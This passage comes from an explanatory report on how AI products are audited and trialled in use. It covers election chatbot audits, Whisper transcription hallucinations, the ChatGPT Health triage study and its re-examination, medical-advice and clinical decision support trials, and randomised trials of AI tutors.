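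Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old figures and policies as current. The consumer group Which? found the same problem in answers to questions about money. Copilot and Google's AI summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024, and ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists.

### The argument over the developer interface

The public uses most chatbots through a website or app, while programmers can send questions to the model through a developer interface (API). Auditors like the API because they can automatically send thousands of questions through it, but it may lack the instructions and safeguards that the company adds to the website or app.

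NPR reported on the nonprofit's audit in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* in November 2026. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web. Microsoft did not dispute the method and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Repeating the test on the website was the right response, and if the results matched, missing safeguards do not explain Claude's errors. But an error rate does not capture everything a safeguard does. For example, States United describes a banner that Claude shows beside election questions, directing people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. The banner does not correct a wrong answer, but it may stop someone from relying on it.

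Companies have objected for years that audits test versions of their models that the public doesn't use. In 2024, testers using developer interfaces found that half of the models' answers to voters' questions were inaccurate. Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* reports Meta's reply that Llama 2, one of the models tested, was for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions. OpenAI and Google objected similarly to a separate Full Fact test of AI-generated images and other false stories. Google added that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but it ran that retest after Full Fact had told it which claims to check.

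De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models, though with web search on, and they acknowledge that voters may see different answers. The objection applies less to deployers. A county election office that builds its own assistant on a developer interface gets the version the auditors tested and has to supply the missing safeguards itself.

### Speakers and languages the product handles badly

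In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published an audit of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. The audit used 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Only some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran recordings through Whisper more than once and listened to the audio where the transcripts differed. They counted an error as a hallucination if Whisper wrote words that nobody had spoken in any form.

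Whisper hallucinated text in about 1.4% of the recordings. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and longer silences made hallucinations more likely. The researchers judged that nearly two in five of the hallucinations could do harm. When one speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The researchers found nothing comparable in rival products, so the fault was in Whisper rather than inherent to automatic transcription.

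A rate of 1.4% is more serious in medical notes than in captions on a holiday video. It could mean an invented sentence in one short recording out of seventy, with nothing to mark it as false. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company whose Whisper-based tool writes up medical appointments, deleted the original audio, so doctors could not check the notes against it. OpenAI told the agency that it was working to reduce hallucinations, and its policies already advised against using Whisper for high-stakes decisions.

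Whisper had improved before the paper came out. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, many of the fabrications no longer appeared. OpenAI released newer transcription models in 2025. But anyone can download Whisper and build it into a product, so older versions may stay in use long after OpenAI has replaced them. The 1.4% figure therefore does not apply to any particular product.

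The voting audits found that models served Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 55% of answers in Spanish as accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Most of the difference came from omissions, which suggests that the models often had the information and left it out. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Testing only in English would not reveal either gap.

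### Confident answers where sources are thin

In the voting audits, the models handled false claims well. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model leading questions based on popular falsehoods, for instance about voting machines and noncitizens. The models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and accepted it in only 1%.

They did best on old accusations of fraud that journalists had already investigated thoroughly, and worse on vaguer or less familiar ones. This makes sense, since a model with a search tool can only repeat a correction that somebody has published. Five of the six failed to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Some hesitation may have been reasonable, because illegal ballot collection had led the state to rerun a 2018 congressional election.

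The models often gave definite answers when the correct answer depended on the voter's circumstances or on a recent change in the law. Thin or outdated sources would matter less if the models' answers expressed more uncertainty. The EBU and BBC also list an over-confident tone among the failures their journalists found in news answers.

In the voting audit, answers that cited no source were accurate and complete only about a third of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched the web for these answers. A deployer could treat a missing source as a simple warning sign and send the answer to a member of staff. But citations are a poor sign of quality, since the two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most.

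### From an audit to a rate of harm

The audit's figure of 13.9% wrong answers would equal a voter's chance of getting a wrong answer only if its questions matched what voters ask, in the same proportions. Gardner's use of autocomplete brings the questions closer to real ones, but someone who types "register to vote Arizona" into Google may write a chatbot three sentences about having just moved house. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their states were high-risk and that the results do not estimate national performance.

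The four worst of the 150 questions, including the Arizona one, accounted for only about 30 of the roughly 270 outdated or inaccurate answers in the two languages. Each of the four got between seven and nine such answers out of 12. If every model had answered those four correctly, the overall rate would have fallen only from about 15% to 13%.

They also asked each question only once, so some differences between models are due to chance. Full Fact reduced this problem by repeating its questions daily, which also exposed answers that changed from one day to the next, but this limited it to 22 questions.

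Audit results also go out of date quickly. Google switched from summaries to links while States United was collecting its data. OpenAI and Anthropic work with Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote, to improve their election answers, and de la Fuente and colleagues note that their June tests may not fully reflect those efforts. An audit can even prompt changes that make its own results obsolete. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how the organization's 2024 research led to stronger safeguards against German election misinformation in Copilot.

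*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous testing for this reason. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less demanding step, asking auditors to state what would make their findings out of date, such as a new model or search tool. It also asks them to report what access they had. The paper scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described that access, and the average was 0.35. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether an objection like Anthropic's applies.

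The harm that products do is the hardest thing to learn from these audits. A wrong answer about a registration deadline doesn't stop a voter from voting if they check the official website or had already registered. Measuring the effect requires studying people as well as answers. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* did this by testing how using AI changed people's political knowledge.

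Evaluating a chatbot also requires comparing it with what people would otherwise use. None of the three American voting audits put the same questions to a poll worker or an ordinary search engine. De la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to take down old pages and documents that chatbots may be reading, but a voter using a search engine could open the same outdated page. Chatbots may well be worse than the alternatives on Arizona's signature rule and better on many simpler questions, but their error rates alone can't establish either.

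## The ChatGPT Health triage audit and its re-examination

ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for medical questions, opened to a limited group of users on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing whether it told people to seek care soon enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney soon challenged that figure. The Mount Sinai team tested a real product on a defined task, which most benchmarks do not do, but the 51.6% figure is based on only two medical conditions.

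### Sixty vignettes and 960 responses

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to suspected appendicitis, and made two versions of each. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance), and whether the message included an anchoring statement (such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"). Running each of the 60 versions under all 16 combinations produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

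ChatGPT Health had to explain its advice briefly, state its confidence and choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: make a routine appointment within a few weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: go to an emergency department now

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. Three physicians had independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct triage level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted one level for the "clear" half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

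On the clear vignettes, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A and 48% at level D. It answered C in 33 of the 64 responses to level D emergencies. Its errors on level A cases were less dangerous because it recommended too much care, usually a routine appointment and never a visit to an emergency department.

During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health answered D all 128 times. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said problems arose in cases with an "element of time", where the advice depends on how long the patient can safely wait.

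Anchoring statements had a smaller effect than some coverage suggested. In the borderline vignettes, the recommended level changed in 13% of responses with such a statement and in 3% without one, and nearly all the changes stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear urgent and emergency vignettes, under-triage was slightly less common with the statements, though the difference could be due to chance. Digital Health Insights therefore overstated the effect when it wrote that ChatGPT Health "was easily persuaded by friends and family members". According to the paper's abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 out of 40.

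The researchers also found that a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, a patient said he had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions.

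Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the crisis banner as inverted, meaning it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. The counts in their supplement only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and all 23 came from one scenario. The researchers also told the journal's referees that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner's appearance and severity. Showing the banner unpredictably is a serious fault whether or not the pattern is inverted.

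### Sixty-four answers about four vignettes

Only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, and they describe two patients, each presented once with measurements and once without. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

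ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). Either figure would have been the headline rate if the researchers had included only that condition. Adding the textbook emergencies to the original four vignettes gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Each of these rates depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, so none of them is the rate for emergencies in general.

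Repeating the vignettes does little to fix this. A pollster who asks four voters the same question 16 times each has 64 answers but still knows the views of only four people. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a sample is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of responses, 64, and m is the number per vignette, 16. The correlation ρ measures how alike the responses to one vignette are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different vignettes, and 1 if they are always identical. The four vignettes produced 13, 15, 5 and 0 errors out of 16, which gives a ρ of about 0.62. The effective number is then 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six.

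The 95% interval around 51.6% would run from about 40% to 63% with 64 separate cases, but with six it runs from about 20% to 82%. Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because the four vignettes are two pairs and nobody drew them at random from a population of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for the clustering when they tested the effects of race, sex, anchoring and access to care, but they report the 51.6% without a margin of error.

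The 16 conditions were a sensible way to answer a different question, whether a patient's race or a friend's opinion changes the advice. In the journal's peer review file, an anonymous referee pointed out that most of these variations hardly affected the advice, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The researchers agreed that the emergency sample was small and the rate imprecise, but replied that "the failures we identified are not ambiguous".

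Other accounts of the study left out how small the sample was. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but does not mention that there were only four such cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage benchmark, cites the result as 51.6% of "clear emergency vignettes", which is impossible with four vignettes.

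The same mistake can make a model look too safe. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models given a default prompt recognised 100% of emergencies (95% interval 98.2% to 100%), but the study had only two emergency cases. An interval that narrow requires about 200 independent answers, so it shows how consistently the models handled those two cases and almost nothing about how they would handle other emergencies. The 50 different high-risk questions that Xiao and colleagues put to ChatGPT-5.5 are much better evidence about emergencies, at least for breathing problems, although they are fewer than 64.

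### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the result came from the exam-style prompt. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through developer interfaces instead.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which AI models had written under a physician's direction. The most striking result came from an asthma case that the researchers gave to five models 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 did so 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. When the models could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios,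 accuracy was 64% with the exam-style prompt and 70% with messages written as a patient might write them.

The second study reused the 60 original vignettes, but only the version of each with a white male patient, no anchoring statement and no obstacle to care. It tested six models in four formats. For two of the formats, the researchers instructed an AI model to rewrite each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two AI judges assigned a level from A to D to each free-text answer.

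| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the highest figure for emergency under-triage was three times the lowest. Free-text answers did worst and forced letter choices did best, the reverse of the first study.

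The effect also varied between models. With the patient-style messages and free text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored nine points lower than with the original prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no lower. A companion paper on smaller downloadable models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), also found that multiple choice helped some models and hurt another. A deployer therefore can't correct a published triage score for its format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

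Changing the instructions can have an even larger effect. In a single trial run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider a condition's seriousness separately from its urgency. Compared with free text without this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74% to 90%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81% to 67%.

### Why the two studies point different ways

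The first study changed several things at once, any of which could have affected the score. Its patient-style messages left out the answer format and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and some also left out measurements. The second study kept the facts of each case fixed, so there are fewer possible explanations for differences in its scores.

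The cases also differed from the originals. In the first study, the patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which is much easier to recognise as an emergency than the original early case. The asthma case was also newly written. In the second study, the six models gave free-text answers to a patient-style rewrite of the original symptom-only asthma vignette, and the judges never scored the advice as D.

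Those scores depend on how the judges handled advice that falls between "within 24–48 hours" (C) and "now" (D), because the scale has no level between them. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as C. When the same models had to give a letter, they chose D every time.

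In the patient-style, free-text format, all 48 emergency scores counted as under-triage were Cs of this kind. A physician who reviewed two of the answers considered them appropriate and safe. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question.

The format may still have changed the models' advice as well as its scoring, because each format produced new answers and a model that has to choose one letter may be more cautious. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this. The first version of their paper covered only the first study, and its title blamed format, "not model capability". The current title says "not only", and they have withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation rescues the models' triage.

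### What the prompt does not explain

Results for the individual vignettes are more informative than the overall rates. The table below shows how often the advice counted as under-triage. Where the two AI judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, patient's voice and free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
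| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |

The free-text format produced an error rate of 50%, almost the same as the original 51.6%, but the similarity is largely a coincidence. Many of the free-text errors were on symptom-only ketoacidosis cases, which ChatGPT Health got right every time.

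The first row is the best evidence in favour of the Mount Sinai audit. In the asthma case with measurements, the other models always sent the patient to the emergency department when given the same exam-style prompt, but ChatGPT Health usually did not, so the prompt alone cannot account for that failure. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor breathing, but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. According to the researchers' log, the product was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the Macquarie comparison, which may partly explain the failure.

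The symptom-only asthma case is harder to judge. The Mount Sinai researchers removed the oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing measurements but kept D as the only correct answer. The Macquarie team's physician did not think D was the only defensible level for someone who could still speak in full sentences. One physician's opinion is not enough to overturn a standard that three physicians based on guidelines, but it does cast doubt on a vignette that accounted for 15 of the 33 errors. The Mount Sinai physicians accepted either C or D for suspected appendicitis, and a different judgement about this asthma case would have cut the headline rate sharply.

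The Macquarie comparison also has a weakness. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in the version they used, and say their 17% should be compared with this 25%. But that version happens to include the only correct answer among ChatGPT Health's 16 symptom-only asthma responses. Four responses are too few to replace the original 64, however repetitive those were.

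Using only that version also left out the anchoring statements. In a separate check from their first study, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptom-only ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight versions without an anchoring statement, but in only one of the eight versions that included one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16 versions. The 17% may therefore be too low for people who mention a friend's reassurance, at least with some models.

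The Mount Sinai audit established that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave advice that was not urgent enough for a worsening asthma attack, and sometimes for ketoacidosis. It also showed that the crisis banner was unreliable. OpenAI needed to know about these faults, and a broad benchmark average could easily have hidden them. The Macquarie study showed that a triage rate can change greatly with the prompt and the scoring, so 51.6% is not a sound estimate for AI models in general, or even for ChatGPT Health in ordinary conversations.

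Neither team tested an ordinary conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would probably get worse advice, because people leave out symptoms and misapply what they read. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what is missing. They propose a multi-turn test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks for the same information receives the same answer.

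### OpenAI's reply and the later versions

OpenAI objected along similar lines. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions and was limiting access while it continued work on safety. The objection to the single-message format is fair, but OpenAI did not offer a multi-turn result for the same asthma case, the obvious way to answer the audit.

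The Mount Sinai researchers do not appear to have published a reply to the Macquarie study. The objection to requiring the model to answer with a letter had already come up in peer review, when a referee suggested letting it answer freely and sorting its replies into the four levels. The researchers kept the letters because they made scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that open-ended advice might be more hedged and confirmed that they had not tested other prompts.

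In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. Physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in those of older models or other physicians. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and the post does not mention the Mount Sinai study.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that the health features were opening to adults across the United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Neither the January audit nor the Macquarie study tested those models. The Mount Sinai team says it plans to evaluate updated versions. Its original vignettes are public, so anyone with access to the new product can test whether it now tells the asthma patient to go to hospital.

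## Trials and field studies with real users

The Mount Sinai and Macquarie researchers controlled what each patient told the chatbot. In ordinary use, people decide what to mention and what to do with the reply. They leave out important facts, misread advice, trust it too much or ignore it, so a model can do well on a test without helping the people who use it. Researchers can measure the effect on users directly with a randomised trial, in which they give the product to people chosen at random and compare their results with those of people who didn't get it.

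### Which questions people hand over

A model's success in use depends partly on what people choose to ask it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out the difference in two sums:

benchmark score = Σ p(x) × t(x)

performance in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here x is a question, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term p(x) is the question's share of the benchmark, which is the same for every model. The term h(x) is its share of the questions people ask, which depends on what they have come to expect of the model.

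In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model can never score lower on a benchmark, because it gets right everything the first one does. But suppose people recognize the first model's limits and use it only for arithmetic. They assume the second can do any mathematics, so they use it equally for all three kinds. The first model is then always right, while the second is right only two-thirds of the time.

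Vafa and colleagues collected almost 19,000 judgements to find out how people form such expectations. Each person saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and estimated its chance of answering another correctly. The researchers then estimated how well eight models matched these expectations. GPT-4 ranked first for users who would rely on a model they thought had at least a 50% chance of being right, but last for users who wanted 99%.

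The second result is much weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from a small language model trained to imitate the survey answers. The calculations show that a better model can do worse in use, but the data offer little evidence that larger models did.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

The best-known trial of chatbots giving medical advice to the public comes from the University of Oxford. Andrew Bean and co-authors published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios from a set of ten, such as one in which a young man develops a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a response, ranging from self-care at home to calling an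 ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers beforehand.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
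|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | about the same as people using a model |

The models did far better on their own than people did with their help, and the control group was better at naming conditions than any group that used a chatbot.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. One person with symptoms of gallstones mentioned stomach pain and vomiting after takeaway meals but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. GPT-4o named a relevant condition at some point in about 66% of its conversations, well below the models' rate when they were given the full scenario. Many participants then left that condition out of their own answer. The models typically suggested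 two or more conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the correct ones.

Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named relevant conditions about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Testing a medical chatbot with simulated users may therefore miss the mistakes the test is meant to find.

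All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do with current models. Follow-up questions from a newer model, such as where the pain is, would draw out some of the missing facts, but better medical knowledge has less effect on whether people then act on the model's answer. The participants were also paid volunteers reading about somebody else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to do so.

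### An assistant that checks clinicians' work

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used GPT-4o in a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult reads the patient's electronic record as the clinical officer fills it in and comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

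This design removes one of the problems in the Oxford study, because nobody has to decide when to consult the model or what to ask it. An earlier version required clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, according to its abstract, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

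Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The improvement was worthwhile, but many errors remained.

Getting these results also took more than a good model. In the first month, visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits without it, where clinicians did not see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed people how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, against 40% without the tool. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once, so advice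 arrived too late. Testing had missed this fault, and engineers had to rewrite part of the system to fix it.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The graders saw only the written notes, so if the tool prompted a clinician to write fuller notes, that clinician could look more competent without treating the patient any differently. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

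*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a second trial, which used patients' health as its main measure. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

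The control group did slightly better in those raw figures, but the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Penda may have had less to gain than most clinics because it already ran regular audits and had used automatic reminders for years.

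The notes did improve again. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

Clinicians usually did not follow the alerts' advice in full, which may help explain why patients did not clearly benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda added no incentives to act on the alerts this time, so the trial is a better guide to what a typical clinic could expect.

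### More than 300,000 conversations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. This appears to be *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, which Meenesh Bhimani and colleagues at the company Hippocratic AI published in 2025. The company makes a telephone agent that follows up with patients, explains their care and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose. For the study, 6,234 licensed clinicians, nearly all nurses, assessed more than 307,000 conversations with four successive versions of the agent. The company's own nurses reviewed the errors these clinicians flagged, and physicians settled the difficult cases.

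As testers found faults and the company corrected them, the share of conversations with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.8%, 98.8% and finally 99.4% in later versions. This is impressive work on a single defined task, with far more testing than most products get.

Despite the title, the callers were clinicians playing patients. A nurse with a decade's experience knows which symptoms matter and is likely to mention them, but many of the Oxford participants did not. The study therefore measures the quality of the agent's advice in realistic conversations, but not what patients would understand or do afterwards. It also had no comparison group, and the company was testing its own product.

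### Three AI tutors, three results

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee over two school years. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some classes at a large American public university a tutor built into their course.

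The trials measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' results are. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 SD moves the same student to about the 36th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | Below grade level, in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in various subjects |
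| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | By choice, during individual practice | As part of the course |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Classes without the tutor |
| Measure | Independent mathematics test | District mathematics test | Final grades |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, paired students and led a discussion afterwards. Almost 70% of students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours requested. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor may have added more than it would in a well-staffed school. Teachers said the tutor also showed them new ways to explain familiar topics. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The trial had only 48 classrooms, so the true gain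 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google ran the trial on its own product, but hired an outside organisation to write and administer the tests.

The Tennessee students could reach an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click but made little use of it. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what would be expected, based on earlier research, from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

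Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure from the same trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He cites the gain of 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low estimated for a full year of active participation. That is a fair figure for the effect of the whole programme on a student who sticks with it. But the programme combines practice exercises with the AI tutor, and no group in the trial had the exercises alone, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI.

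At the university, classes with the tutor got lower grades than other sections of the same course, and their activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. The drop in grades was larger among students who were the first in their family to attend university. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities. That is plausible, though some of the fall in website activity could be due to students looking things up in the tutor instead.

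The loss in grades is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Across all courses, it was 0.29 SD and only borderline statistically significant. With only 30 instructors in the trial, differences in their teaching or marking could affect the result, and grades can reward participation as well as knowledge. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, explains that such trials are still needed because how instructors use AI is related to who they are and what they teach, so comparing classes that happened to adopt it would be much less informative.

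University students can also benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. One gave students a short quiz before class, asked them to explain their answers and asked follow-up questions before letting them continue. A tool like this gives students extra work, whereas a tutor that answers questions on demand may let them skip some.

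The best evidence that a tool's design matters comes from studies that vary the design within one setting. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version limited to tutoring did not cause that harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most encouraging results on a delayed test came from building the tutor into practice that students had to master, though the gains were only marginally significant.

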